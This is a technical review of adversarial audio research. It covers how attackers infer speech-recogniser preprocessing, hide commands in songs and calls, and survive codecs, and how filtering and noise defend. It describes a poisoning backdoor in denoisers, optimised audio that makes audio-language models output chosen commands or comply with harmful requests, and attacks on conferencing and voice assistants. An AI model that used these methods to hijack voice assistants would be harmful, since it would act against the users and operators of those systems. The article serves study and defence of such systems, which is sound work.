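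An attacker may not always need to know the speaker's words in advance either. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) describes a network that uses the last few moments of speech to generate a perturbation for what comes next, to disrupt eavesdropping software. To overcome noise reduction, its developers retrained it with a denoiser in front of the recogniser. However, disrupting a transcript is easier than inserting a command, and none of these studies attacked a commercial voice assistant through its own microphone and denoiser.

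An attacker who can alter the denoiser's training data does not need to perturb the input audio. In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) replaced 10% of the training pairs with pairs that had clean speech as the input and silence as the desired output. The resulting denoisers worked almost normally on noisy speech but output silence when given clean speech. The researchers recorded 60 voices with a smartphone in a quiet room, and these recordings triggered the effect every time in one denoiser and 96.7% of the time in another.

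They then replaced the silence with a synthetic voice saying "this is a test". When clean speech from a standard test collection triggered the effect, Whisper transcribed exactly that phrase 84% of the time with one denoiser and 46% with another. Zhou and colleagues suspect a poorer synthetic voice caused the lower figure. The attacker has to choose the phrase before training and cannot control when someone speaks clearly enough to trigger it.

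## What must an attacker know about the preprocessing, and how can it be learned?

To control the output of a neural denoiser, an attacker needs its weights, which may be millions of numbers, but distracting listeners with a tone that the low-pass filter removes takes only a rough idea of the cut-off. The table gives estimates of how much a wrong guess about each setting would harm the attack and lists ways an attacker could find the true value. It includes frame length, a setting of feature extraction, because some of the same attacks depend on it.

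| Setting | Cost of a wrong guess | How an attacker could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample rate of the model's input | High for folded sound: an 18 kHz tone lands at 2 kHz if the rate is 16,000, but at 6 kHz if it is 24,000 | Usually standard (16,000) or documented |
| Filter cut-off | Low for a tone far above it, high for one just above it | Inferable, because it lies near half the sample rate |
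| Filter steepness | Low for a tone far above the cut-off, high for folded sound | Documented for open libraries |
| Resampling algorithm | Folded sound fails completely if the software filters properly; other attacks lose little | Public in open software, rarely stated for hosted services |
| Type and weights of the noise reducer | Near-total failure for an attack on the denoiser itself | Public for open denoisers, otherwise secret |
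| Voice activity threshold | Quiet parts of the attack never reach the model | Sometimes documented, otherwise inferable by trial |
| Pre-emphasis | Moderate: the attacker misjudges the strength of each frequency | Visible in open code |
| Frame length | Moderate for reversed audio and random phase | Standard, usually 20 to 25 ms |

Experiments support only some of these entries. The clearest evidence is that Schwarzer and colleagues' perturbations failed on denoisers they were not designed for. The weaker results for random phase in the 2019 hidden-voice study also suggest that transform settings matter. The other entries mostly follow from how each step works.

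An attacker who stays well above the cut-off often does not need to know how steep the filter is, because even the short resampling filter described earlier removes almost all of a 10 kHz tone. This margin does not help if the attacker has the sample rate wrong. A system that works at 24,000 samples a second keeps sound up to nearly 12 kHz, including the 10 kHz tone.

Pre-emphasis typically subtracts about 97% of the previous sample from each sample. At 16,000 samples a second, this reduces a 200 Hz tone to about 8% of its amplitude and raises a 4,000 Hz tone to about 139%. An attacker who overlooks this step will misjudge how strongly a perturbation reaches the model. But pre-emphasis is reversible, so it cannot make two different recordings identical.

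An attacker can also work around a step without understanding it. When Chen and colleagues hid commands in music, the open-source recogniser DeepSpeech had trouble with the first word of each command. They suspected that speech detection or noise reduction was the cause but did not establish this. Instead, they put the word "hey" in front of each command and ignored it when measuring success.

### What vendors disclose

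Vendors document the sample rate better than other preprocessing details, as in the OpenAI and Android rules described earlier. An attacker can learn more about the preprocessing in open recognisers such as Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, because anyone can read the code that prepares their input.

Some vendors also document noise reduction. For example, OpenAI lists its default setting, and Google Cloud gives developers advice on it. An attacker can often find out whether a service normally uses a denoiser, but not whether a particular application has turned it on or whether the phone has already cleaned the audio. A brief search found no vendor that publishes its denoiser's weights or the shape of its resampling filter for a hosted service, though some may.

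A service may also resample audio internally, so the model may work at a different rate from the one the service accepts. The documented input rate therefore gives only an upper limit on the frequencies that reach the model.

This partial disclosure doesn't fit well into the scheme that Abdullah and colleagues proposed in their 2020 survey. They treat preprocessing as a single category, so an attacker who knows one component counts as knowing them all. In practice, an attacker may know the exact sample rate but nothing about the denoiser. The survey, now six years old, gives Microsoft's speaker recognition service as an example of a system with documented feature extraction and undisclosed preprocessing, and lists both as unknown for Google's speech service, Alexa and Siri.

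### Identifying preprocessing by queries

If the documentation doesn't give the preprocessing settings, an attacker may be able to work them out from the system's responses. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) demonstrated this for image classifiers in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. They also measured how much less effective attacks are when they ignore the preprocessing.

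They studied attacks in which the attacker sees only the classifier's final label. Such an attack makes many small random changes to a picture, notes which ones alter the label, and gradually finds a wrongly labelled picture that is close to the original. The researchers judged each attack by the average size of its final perturbation, so a smaller number means a better attack. These are the results for one widely used attack, HopSkipJump, when any wrong label counted as success:

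| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224, single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural denoiser (SwinIR) | 24.4 | 10.5 |

Bilinear shrinking made the perturbation about seven times larger, which is the basis for the paper's claim that one preprocessor can make attacks up to seven times less effective. With another attack, the perturbation stopped getting smaller after about 10,000 queries and remained larger than the one achieved by an attacker who knew the preprocessing.

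Preprocessing can turn several different test pictures into the same picture. This many-to-one property helps other attackers, but in this case the attacker learns nothing from the extra queries. Part of the perturbation also changes details that the software discards.

The share of pixels discarded explains the result with single pixels. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who changes all pixels equally therefore needs a perturbation about 4.6 (√21) times larger to have the same effect on the pixels that remain. Multiplying 3.6 by this ratio gives 16.5, the value Sitawarin and colleagues measured.

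The same calculation suggests a much smaller penalty for audio. Going from 48,000 to 16,000 samples a second discards two thirds of the frequency range, so a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would have to be about 1.7 times (√3) larger. An attacker who can upload files may avoid this increase by submitting audio at 16,000 samples a second. Noise reduction could be a bigger obstacle. With the image denoiser, the perturbation was nearly seven times larger, and knowing about the denoiser removed only part of the attacker's disadvantage.

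To identify an unknown preprocessor, the researchers used a guess-and-check method:

1. They searched for two nearly identical pictures with different labels. The pictures differed in one pixel by a single brightness step, so almost any further change was likely to give both the same label. This took about 40 queries.
2. They guessed a preprocessor, such as bilinear shrinking to 224 pixels, and calculated altered versions of both pictures that this preprocessor would turn into exactly the same output as before.
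3. They submitted the altered versions. If the guess was right, the labels could not change. If it was wrong, at least one label probably would.

The researchers tested this on image classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, because the published settings let them check their answers. Finding the crop took 52 queries on average, and finding the JPEG quality took 70. Finding the shrinking method and target size took 632 queries when they considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only about 49 when they considered just the common sizes. An attacker has to do this only once per system, and can identify consecutive steps one at a time.

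For speech, the attacker would first need to find two almost identical recordings that produce different transcripts. Such pairs probably exist, and a transcript of several words gives more opportunities for a visible change than a single label. The system would also have to accept audio files and transcribe the same file identically each time. Playback through the air would not work, because room noise would be much larger than the difference between the two recordings. A diffusion denoiser would cause the same problem because it adds random noise of its own.

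The attacker must also be able to list the plausible preprocessors and calculate which changes each would ignore. This is easy for down-sampling because only a few sample rates and libraries are in common use, and because filtering is linear, so the attacker can compute sounds that can be added without changing the output. A denoiser is harder because the attacker can't narrow its weights to a short list of likely values, although they could test whether a service uses a well-known open one.

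The number of queries would probably not be the main obstacle. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier black-box attacks on speech that needed about 1,500 to 300,000 queries per piece of audio, so a few hundred more would add little. But some targets allow no queries. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a caller trying to evade telephone surveillance, who never sees the transcripts.

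### How much protection does secrecy give?

If attackers benefit from knowing the preprocessing, a defender might keep it secret or change it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to detect the type of an attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Magika read only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. Its weights were public, and with them the researchers could mislead it 90% of the time by changing five bytes, or 13 if the file still had to open normally.

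The researchers then trained private versions and attacked them through substitute models they had trained on similar data. When the private version differed only in the randomness of its training, an attack built on one substitute and limited to ten changed bytes succeeded 35% of the time.

In a further test, keeping the preprocessing secret made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The private version read its bytes from slightly different places in the file, which made an attack built on a single substitute much less likely to work. But training up to 4,096 substitutes, each with randomly chosen positions, and looking for changes that fooled all of them raised the success rate above 90%. Sending test files to the private version narrowed down the likely positions and reduced the number of substitutes needed.

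Nasr and colleagues got better results with a secret key, which they used to scramble the input with one round of AES, an encryption method that normally uses at least ten, before the model read it. Even an attacker with 512 substitutes then succeeded only about 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. The key works better because an attacker can try a large share of the plausible byte positions, but not of the possible keys. The defence is weaker against an attacker who queries the private version directly than against one who relies on substitutes.

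Most audio settings are easy to guess because there are only a few common sample rates, resamplers and frame lengths. Hiding them would probably delay a determined attacker only briefly. The weights of a privately trained denoiser are harder to guess, but a vendor that uses an open denoiser does not have this protection.

Encrypting audio in the same way would probably damage speech recognition. More than one round of AES substantially reduced accuracy even in classifying file types, which differ in obvious ways. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the method would suit tasks with subtler patterns, and speech recognition is likely such a task.

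### Does adversarial audio transfer between recognisers?

An attacker who cannot discover how a system works may develop the attack on a surrogate system and rely on it transferring to the target. If this worked reliably, keeping the preprocessing or the model secret would offer little protection. The two surveys draw opposite conclusions about transfer from different experiments.

Abdullah and colleagues trained sets of nine DeepSpeech recognisers with the same design and data. They altered 98 recordings to make one recogniser output commands such as "open the door", then played the altered recordings to the others. None of the 17,243 samples worked. Nor did any of about 240,000 samples made with a different method, even between recognisers that had started training from the same random numbers. They blamed the failures on small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the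 training. Samples worked on other recognisers only when the target text was almost the same as the original. When the target was the recogniser's own second choice of transcript, 40% of the strongest samples worked.

Chen and colleagues used one of the same attack methods but made the perturbation robust to added noise and restricted it to the main speech frequencies. Five of the ten commands they hid in a song clip transferred to other systems. Microsoft's speech service recognised "turn off the light" in 87 of 92 samples, but "open the front door" in only 13 of 59.

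They counted a sample as successful if the command appeared anywhere among the service's five most likely transcripts. This generous standard cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues checked the ten most likely transcripts in the first experiment and found none of their commands. The strength of the perturbation is a more likely explanation. In the successful samples, it had between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the music's amplitude, so it may have contained something close to the spoken command. "Turn off the light" usually worked on Microsoft's service but failed on two later versions of DeepSpeech, the recogniser used to create it, which also suggests that the audio did more than exploit a quirk of one model.

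Filters, resamplers and denoisers are designed to preserve speech, so a perturbation made from speech has a good chance of surviving them even if the attacker knows none of their settings. The zero-query attack by Fang and colleagues uses such a perturbation. It starts with a quiet synthetic recording of the command, mixes it into other audio and adjusts it on several different surrogate models at once. Fang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in every case on four online services, 16 open recognisers and two commercial voice-controlled devices, without querying any of them in advance. The perturbation had about 8% of the original's amplitude for the online services and 16% for the devices, which received it over the air.

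Much quieter perturbations can also transfer, depending on the models. In *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), Olivier, Abdullah (lead author of the sceptical survey) and Raj studied recognisers that first learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech, a method called self-supervised pretraining. The three researchers built perturbations with about 3% of the speech's amplitude on two such recognisers, used a third to decide when to stop, and tested them on twelve others.

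| Target recognisers | Share of attacker's words in the transcript | Errors against the true words |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on similar recordings | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other recordings | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without such pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The researchers also trained recognisers of one design with and without pretraining, and found that the perturbations transferred well only when both the surrogate and the target were pretrained. They suggest that pretraining leads different models to learn similar features.

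Feature extraction also affects transfer. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues built very small recognisers for nine spoken digits, and 42% of adversarial samples transferred between them. The rate rose to 60% when they replaced the fixed mel-frequency coefficients with trainable layers. It fell to 4% when they increased the number of words in each recording. The experiment is probably a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size in a full recogniser.

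Later work has made attacks transfer more easily, but how far they transfer remains unsettled. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) improved transfer on three modern recognisers by guiding the perturbation towards basic acoustic features of speech. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that untargeted attacks transferred between two related self-supervised recognisers, raising the word error rate from 2% to as much as 19%, but had no effect on Whisper. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports transfer in the opposite direction, from a small Whisper model to larger ones and to both of those self-supervised types. Its attack alters speech features and rebuilds the sound from them instead of adjusting the waveform directly, which may explain the difference.

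The strongest recent evidence concerns private models that companies adapt from public ones, a case where the 2020 survey suggested attacks might transfer. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) adapted four public recognisers to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the adapted versions using only the public originals. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the perturbation's average amplitude was at most about 4.5% of the speech's. Up to 1,000 hours of additional training did not remove the weakness. The attacks made the transcript wrong but did not insert a chosen command.

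An adapted model usually keeps the sample rate and feature extraction of the original, because its learned weights depend on them. An attacker who correctly guesses the public original therefore learns those settings and only has to discover what the company added in front of the model, such as a denoiser.

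## How does knowledge of the preprocessing shape adversarial audio?

An attacker who has learned or guessed the preprocessing can include it in the calculation that produces the adversarial audio. Most such calculations are versions of one optimisation problem. The attacker starts with a recording *x* and looks for a perturbation *d* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*L*(*f*(*P*(*x* + *d*)), *y*) + *λA*(*x*, *d*)

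Here *P* is the preprocessing, *f* is the feature extraction and model together, and *y* is the transcript the attacker wants. The loss *L* measures how far the output is from *y*, and *A* measures how noticeable the perturbation is to a listener. A larger weight *λ* gives a quieter perturbation that is more likely to fail. Many attacks replace the second term with a fixed limit on the perturbation. In an untargeted attack, *y* is the correct transcript and the attacker tries to make *L* large.

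People hear the full audio, *x* + *d*, but the model receives only the preprocessed version, *P*(*x* + *d*). The attacker's knowledge of *P* determines which loss to minimise.

| What the attacker does about *P* | Loss to minimise | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) | Works on the model alone, but may fail after preprocessing |
| Uses its exact settings | *L*(*f*(*P*(*x* + *d*)), *y*) | Works with those settings, but may fail with others |
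| Considers a range of settings | The average of *L* over that range | Works with most of them, but is usually easier to hear |

### Energy in a discarded band

Perturbation in a frequency band that the preprocessing removes makes the attack more audible without affecting the model. Suppose a perturbation has an amplitude of 4 below 4,000 Hz and 3 above it, in arbitrary units, and a phone line removes everything above 4,000 Hz. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, and the energies of separate bands add up, so the line removes 9/25, or 36%, of the perturbation's energy.

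| Attacker's choice | Amplitude below 4,000 Hz | Amplitude above 4,000 Hz | Total energy | Energy reaching the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the filter | 4 | 3 | 25 | 16 |
| Move all the energy to the lower band | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Leave out the upper part | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

An attacker who ignores the filter wastes 36% of the perturbation's energy. Accounting for the filter lets the attacker make the useful part a quarter stronger without adding energy, or make the whole perturbation about 2 decibels quieter with the same effect. The example assumes that all frequencies are equally audible and equally useful, which is at best roughly true.

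A loss of 2 decibels, about a third of its energy, can make an optimised perturbation fail completely, because its parts work together and an attacker who wants it to be quiet makes it only just strong enough.

Researchers usually compute perturbations at the model's own sample rate, so ordinary down-sampling to 16,000 samples a second does not weaken them. They become less effective when a step removes frequencies that this rate preserves. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) tested an attack that makes audio-language models comply with harmful requests. After the researchers resampled the finished audio to 8,000 samples a second, a step they had not planned for when they made it, the attack succeeded on 3 to 10 of 23 requests, depending on the model. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), on a denial-of-service attack against speech language models, also reports that compression, resampling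 and filtering can interfere with optimised perturbations.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares several untargeted attacks on a small version of Whisper, with and without a low-pass filter in front of it.

| Audio | Word error rate, no filter | Word error rate, low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Basic gradient attack | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Gradient attack designed to transfer | 78.8% | 42.0% |
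| Sound that silences the transcript | 99.5% | 7.5% |
| Altered speech features | 75.4% | 68.4% |

The first three attacks add a perturbation directly to the waveform, and the filter removes much of their effect. The last one changes speech features and penalizes energy above 6,000 Hz. Most of its changes therefore fall in the frequencies where speech normally is, so a filter that preserves speech also preserves the attack. Ten volunteers could not tell the altered audio from the original in 86% of pairs, so an attack can survive a filter without being obvious to listeners. The attack caused errors but did not insert chosen words.

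In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) tested a silencing sound on the smallest Whisper model and found that a low-pass filter weakened it most when the cut-off was between 6,500 and 7,000 Hz. They suggest that the attack depends on frequencies in this range. If so, a lower cut-off should have weakened the attack at least as much, because it removes those frequencies too. Chance may explain part of the result, because they ran most of their tests only once.

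### Gradients through the preprocessing

To find a perturbation, a program usually computes a gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight change to each audio sample. It adjusts all the samples a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the calculation hundreds or thousands of times. With preprocessing in between, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

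∂*L*/∂*d* = (∂*L*/∂*P*) · (∂*P*/∂*d*)

Filtering and down-sampling are linear, so for them the second factor consists of the filter's fixed weights. The gradient is zero at any frequency the filter removes completely, so plain gradient descent adds no energy there.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) applied the chain rule to feature extraction, which they call preprocessing. They added its steps (division into frames, the Fourier transform, the magnitude and the logarithm) to the recogniser's neural network as extra layers, each with a known derivative. For the squared magnitude, *a*² + *b*², the derivatives are 2*a* and 2*b*.

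Vaidya and colleagues rebuilt sound from features in 2015. A gradient method avoids this step because it starts from real audio and needs only the effect of small changes to it. Schönherr and colleagues could alter a ten-second recording in under two minutes on a desktop processor.

Codecs, which compress audio for storage or transmission, are harder to include. They round numbers, and a slight change before rounding usually doesn't change the result. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to adjust the audio. A common remedy is to run the real codec but compute the gradient as if the codec had left the sound unchanged.

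Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested how well this approximation works. They placed several codecs in front of Whisper and tried to cause errors by changing each sample by at most 0.5% of full scale. The word error rate rose to 59% with MP3 and 22% with Opus, a codec common in internet calls. It was about 7% with three neural codecs, which store sound as a series of patterns chosen from learned lists.

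The researchers then replaced each choice of a single pattern with a weighted blend of patterns, but only while computing the attack. The blend changes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient. This attack led to substantially more errors at most compression settings, which suggests that the poor approximation caused much of the earlier failure.

### Hiding changes below the hearing threshold

Schönherr and colleagues also wanted to hide the perturbation from listeners. They used the model of human hearing from MP3 compression to calculate the masking threshold at each frequency and moment. Their program scaled down the gradient wherever a change would be easy to hear.

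An allowance limited how far the perturbation could exceed the calculated threshold. The table shows the effect of this allowance on speech recordings after 500 steps. The last column averages the excess over all frequencies and times.

| Allowance | Word error rate against the attacker's text | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
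| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

The excess does not reach zero because a change at one frequency spills over into its neighbours. More computation partly made up for a strict limit. With up to 5,000 steps and text short enough for the recording, at least 91% of attempts produced exactly the attacker's text, even with no allowance.

Twenty-two people then transcribed original and altered recordings in a soundproof room. Their error rate was 12.6% for both, and nobody understood the hidden text. In a separate test, however, 27 people compared the versions directly and usually rated the altered ones lower, so the added noise was sometimes audible.

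These results come from an older type of recogniser, built with Kaldi and trained on about 80 hours of newspaper text read aloud. The researchers gave it the audio files directly, without passing them through a codec or playing them aloud in a room.

MP3 compression is a particular problem for this kind of hiding because it discards sound according to the same masking thresholds. When Schönherr and colleagues compressed some of their audio as MP3, the recogniser no longer transcribed the attacker's text correctly, but it did not recover the original words either. An attacker who expects compression may have to make the perturbation more audible.

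### Averaging over uncertain settings

If the attacker does not know the preprocessing settings, the program can vary them at random at each step, for instance by changing the filter cut-off or the amount of noise. Changes to the audio that help with most settings accumulate, while those that help with only a few tend to cancel out. This method, called expectation over transformation, minimises the average loss over the range of settings.

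A perturbation that must work under several possible preprocessing settings is usually easier to hear. If the cut-off could be either 4,000 or 8,000 Hz, sound below 4,000 Hz gets through in both cases, while sound between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz gets through only with the higher cut-off. The perturbation therefore moves into the lower band, which contains most speech and where hearing is sensitive. It must also be strong enough to work under the less favourable settings.

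In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid spoken commands in songs to attack a Kaldi model released in 2016. For songs delivered as files, they looked for a small change that would make the model detect the same speech sounds as in the command. These songs failed when played aloud because the loudspeaker and microphone added noise and distortion.

The researchers first recorded this noise with their own equipment and added it to the song during optimisation. They expected the result to work only with that equipment, so they switched to random noise, which made the songs work with three loudspeakers at 1.5 metres.

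| | As a file | Over the air |
|---|---|---|
| Commands tested | 12 | 2 |
| Words recognised | 100% | 60–96% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 14–18.6 dB | 1.3–1.7 dB |
| Perturbation's amplitude relative to the song | 12–20% | 82–86% |
| Listeners who noticed something abnormal | 15–28% | 59–68% |

The over-the-air songs needed a perturbation almost as strong as the music. None of the 204 people in the listening survey identified a command, and those who heard noise mostly blamed the loudspeaker. The success rates count individual words, so the rate for complete commands was lower. The "device" was a phone that recorded the sound, and the researchers then sent the recording to Kaldi.

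Audibility remains a problem with newer recognisers. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, writes that people can typically hear over-the-air attacks and that even successful ones are not truly imperceptible.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, used the same principle against Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model. When supplied as files, their sounds made the model output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" in every trial. For playback through the air, they optimised the sounds while shifting them randomly in time, adding noise and blanking out parts of the spectrogram.

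### Attacks through conferencing software

Conferencing software processes a call's audio before it reaches a recogniser at the other end. In *When Evil Calls*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) studied attacks through Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet. They call their attack TAINT, short for "Targeted Adversarial Voice over IP Network".

The researchers first sent a tone of steadily rising frequency through each program and compared the output with the input. All five programs weakened the lowest and highest frequencies. Skype also suppressed the tone suddenly between 1,800 and 2,000 Hz, and Teams behaved similarly. The researchers suspect that noise suppression treated the tone as noise. The same recording came out slightly differently each time, so even an attacker with perfect documentation could not have known *P* exactly.

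Liu and colleagues then ran eight earlier attack methods with Zoom between the attacker and the recogniser. Six of them, including CommanderSong, failed on all ten samples, and the 2019 hidden-voice attack by Abdullah and colleagues worked on one. Only OCCAM, which starts from a working command and gradually disguises it, succeeded on all ten, but the amplitude of its perturbation rose from 17% of the original's without Zoom to about 34% with it.

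TAINT sends trial sounds through the real conferencing program and estimates from the final transcripts alone which changes help, so it does not need a formula for the program's processing. It also restricts the perturbation to frequencies that the program lets through. With at most 1,500 queries per sample, it succeeded with all ten commands in each of 20 combinations of conferencing program and commercial transcription service.

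When audio was sent through Zoom to Google's service, TAINT's perturbation had about 16% of the original audio's amplitude, less than half the figure for OCCAM, and TAINT used a twentieth as many queries. The two methods also search differently, so these improvements cannot all be attributed to the frequency limit.

The researchers also played the output of the calls through a loudspeaker half a metre from three voice assistants. At least eight of ten commands worked within three attempts for every combination of calling app and assistant except one. Google Assistant recognised only five of the ten commands sent through Teams, possibly because its speech detector rejected the aeroplane noise in which the researchers had hidden them.

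Network quality mattered too. Audio prepared for a good connection worked every time at 800 kilobits a second (kbps), but only half the time at 400 kbps with long delays and 6% packet loss. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate Zoom on a bad connection and used it to optimise new audio.

Almost no listeners understood the hidden commands, but between 19% and 41% found the sounds intrusive, depending on the program, and 48% of those who heard the Skype versions thought someone was talking. The study used commercial services as they were in 2022, so its success rates may not apply to current ones.

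### Compression and newer audio-language models

In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test of whether adversarial audio survives codecs. They attacked three open audio-language models released in 2024 and 2025, with full knowledge of each. They changed the internal representation of a neural codec, EnCodec, rather than adjusting the waveform directly, and decoded the result into sound. During optimisation, they passed this sound through Opus at randomly chosen bitrates and then resampled it to 16,000 samples a second.

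The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, included the attacker's exact words in its answer. The researchers had not used MP3 or AAC during optimisation.

| Task of the attacked model | No codec | Opus, 16 kbps | Opus, 64 kbps | MP3, 64 kbps | AAC, 64 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering bank customers | 82% | 36% | 76% | 80% | 54% |
| Assessing job interviews in English | 84% | 48% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
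| Detecting AI-generated music | 95% | 23% | 88% | 73% | 43% |
| Detecting copyrighted music | 100% | 29% | 93% | 84% | 56% |

The attack carried over well to MP3 but less well to AAC. On the banking task with Qwen2-Audio, it almost never survived AAC. It succeeded much less often at 16 kbps than at 64 kbps, even though 16 kbps was one of the settings included in the average loss. The average loss can be low even when the loss at one difficult setting is high.

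Averaging was still essential at low bitrates. In a test on detecting AI-generated music, an attack optimised without a codec never succeeded with Opus at 32 kbps or below, while the averaged version succeeded up to 60% of the time. When no codec was applied, averaging reduced the success rate only from 100% to 97.5%.

Roh and colleagues also trained a conventional waveform attack with Opus in the same way and at the same signal-to-noise ratio. On the banking task with Qwen2-Audio, it succeeded at most 26% of the time at 64 kbps and above, compared with 80% to 88% for their own attack. They attribute the gap to frequency, because 88.4% of their perturbation's energy was below 4,000 Hz, where codecs preserve the most detail, compared with 70.1% for the waveform perturbation. EnCodec's decoder produces little sound at higher frequencies, so even random changes to its internal representation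 end up mostly in the lower band.

This explanation is probably incomplete. If a codec removed everything above 4,000 Hz, the waveform perturbation would still keep about 84% of its amplitude. The waveform attack also did no better at 192 kbps, where Opus discards little, than at 128 kbps. Perhaps it was harder to optimise. In this comparison, both perturbations had about half the amplitude of the original speech, making them much larger than the perturbations that Schönherr and colleagues tried to hide.

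Roh and colleagues report that the attack by Sadasivan and colleagues almost always failed after compression with EnCodec. The random shifts, noise and gaps used in its optimisation did not make it robust to the codec.

Making an attack robust to processing can also make it somewhat less effective on unprocessed files. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) describes attacks on models that classify sounds such as sirens or barking, rather than transcribe speech. The attacks survived MP3 compression at 32 kbps, resampling to 8,000 samples a second and strong low-pass filtering. One method was stronger on files given directly to publicly available models, while another survived playback and re-recording better.

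An attacker who knew the codec still needed to know the model. The perturbations that Roh and colleagues made for one audio-language model did not work on the other two unless re-optimised.

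## Can the same operations protect a recogniser?

Attacks optimised without a filter or codec often fail when the audio passes through one before reaching the model. A defender can therefore add such a step deliberately, by lowering the sample rate, filtering the audio, or removing or adding noise before recognition. Prescott and colleagues point out that this works on existing models without retraining. It serves a different purpose from anti-aliasing, which prevents false frequencies from forming. It does nothing against ultrasonic commands, because the microphone has already turned them into ordinary speech frequencies.

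The defence relies on speech tolerating more change than a perturbation does. Recognisers are trained on many voices, rooms and levels of noise, so a slightly muffled or noisier "turn off the lights" usually gives the same transcript. A small disturbance can stop a quiet perturbation from working.

### Attacks that did not expect the defence

CommanderSong describes an attack that hides commands in songs, and tests two defences against it using the command "open the door". Adding moderate noise stopped almost all the songs delivered as files, but few of the over-the-air versions, which had been optimised with random noise. Lowering the sample rate by 30%, for instance from 8,000 to 5,600 samples a second, stopped nearly all songs of both kinds, as the optimisation had not included down-sampling.

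A figure of about 90% for low-pass filtering comes from a student course project at the University of Colorado. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) reports that the students' filter recovered the original text from 90.11% of a set of attacks on DeepSpeech, but noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary speech.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, Chang, Chen and colleagues protected a system that checks whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person. They tested defences against FakeBob, a black-box attack that repeatedly submits audio and uses the system's similarity scores to decide what to change next. Adding noise worked far better than removing it and made the attack 25 times slower, probably because it also made the scores that guide FakeBob less precise. They note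 that simpler defences borrowed from image recognition, such as smoothing each sample with its neighbours, had already failed against this attack.

In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked the transcription services of Amazon, Microsoft, iFLYTEK and Tencent. They altered the internal features from which a speech synthesiser produces a command, rather than adding a perturbation to a recording. They then tested whether 44 successful samples still worked after down-sampling.

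| Defence | Attack and target | Result | Cost to ordinary recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample rate lowered by 30% | CommanderSong on Kaldi | 0% of file attacks and 8% of over-the-air attacks succeed | 91% still recognised |
| Low-pass filter | Gradient attack on DeepSpeech | Original text recovered in 90.11% of cases | "Noticeable" |
| Noise removal | FakeBob on speaker verification | Success falls from 100% to 56% | Longer processing time |
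| Added noise | FakeBob on speaker verification | Success falls from 100% to 5.2% | Slight |
| Down-sampling to 12,000 | ALIF on four services | 38.64% of working samples survive | None given |
| Down-sampling to 8,000 | ALIF on four services | 20.45% of working samples survive | None given |

ALIF survived better than some earlier black-box attacks. According to Cheng and colleagues, down-sampling to 12,000 samples a second and back defeated OCCAM completely. They attribute the difference to ALIF changing sound mainly in the frequency range of speech. ALIF's samples may also have been closer to speech. Native English speakers got 55% of the words wrong, so they understood a good part of what they heard, and several of the paper's reviewers found the samples easy to understand.

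The results also vary in ways that frequency doesn't explain. Amazon's service recognised one of 12 samples after down-sampling to 12,000 Hz but three after down-sampling to 8,000 Hz, even though the lower rate removes more of the signal. The most effective defence, a filter that removed everything below 500 Hz, left only six of the 44 samples working. Such a filter also removes part of every genuine voice, so the defence is hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary commands it would make unrecognisable.

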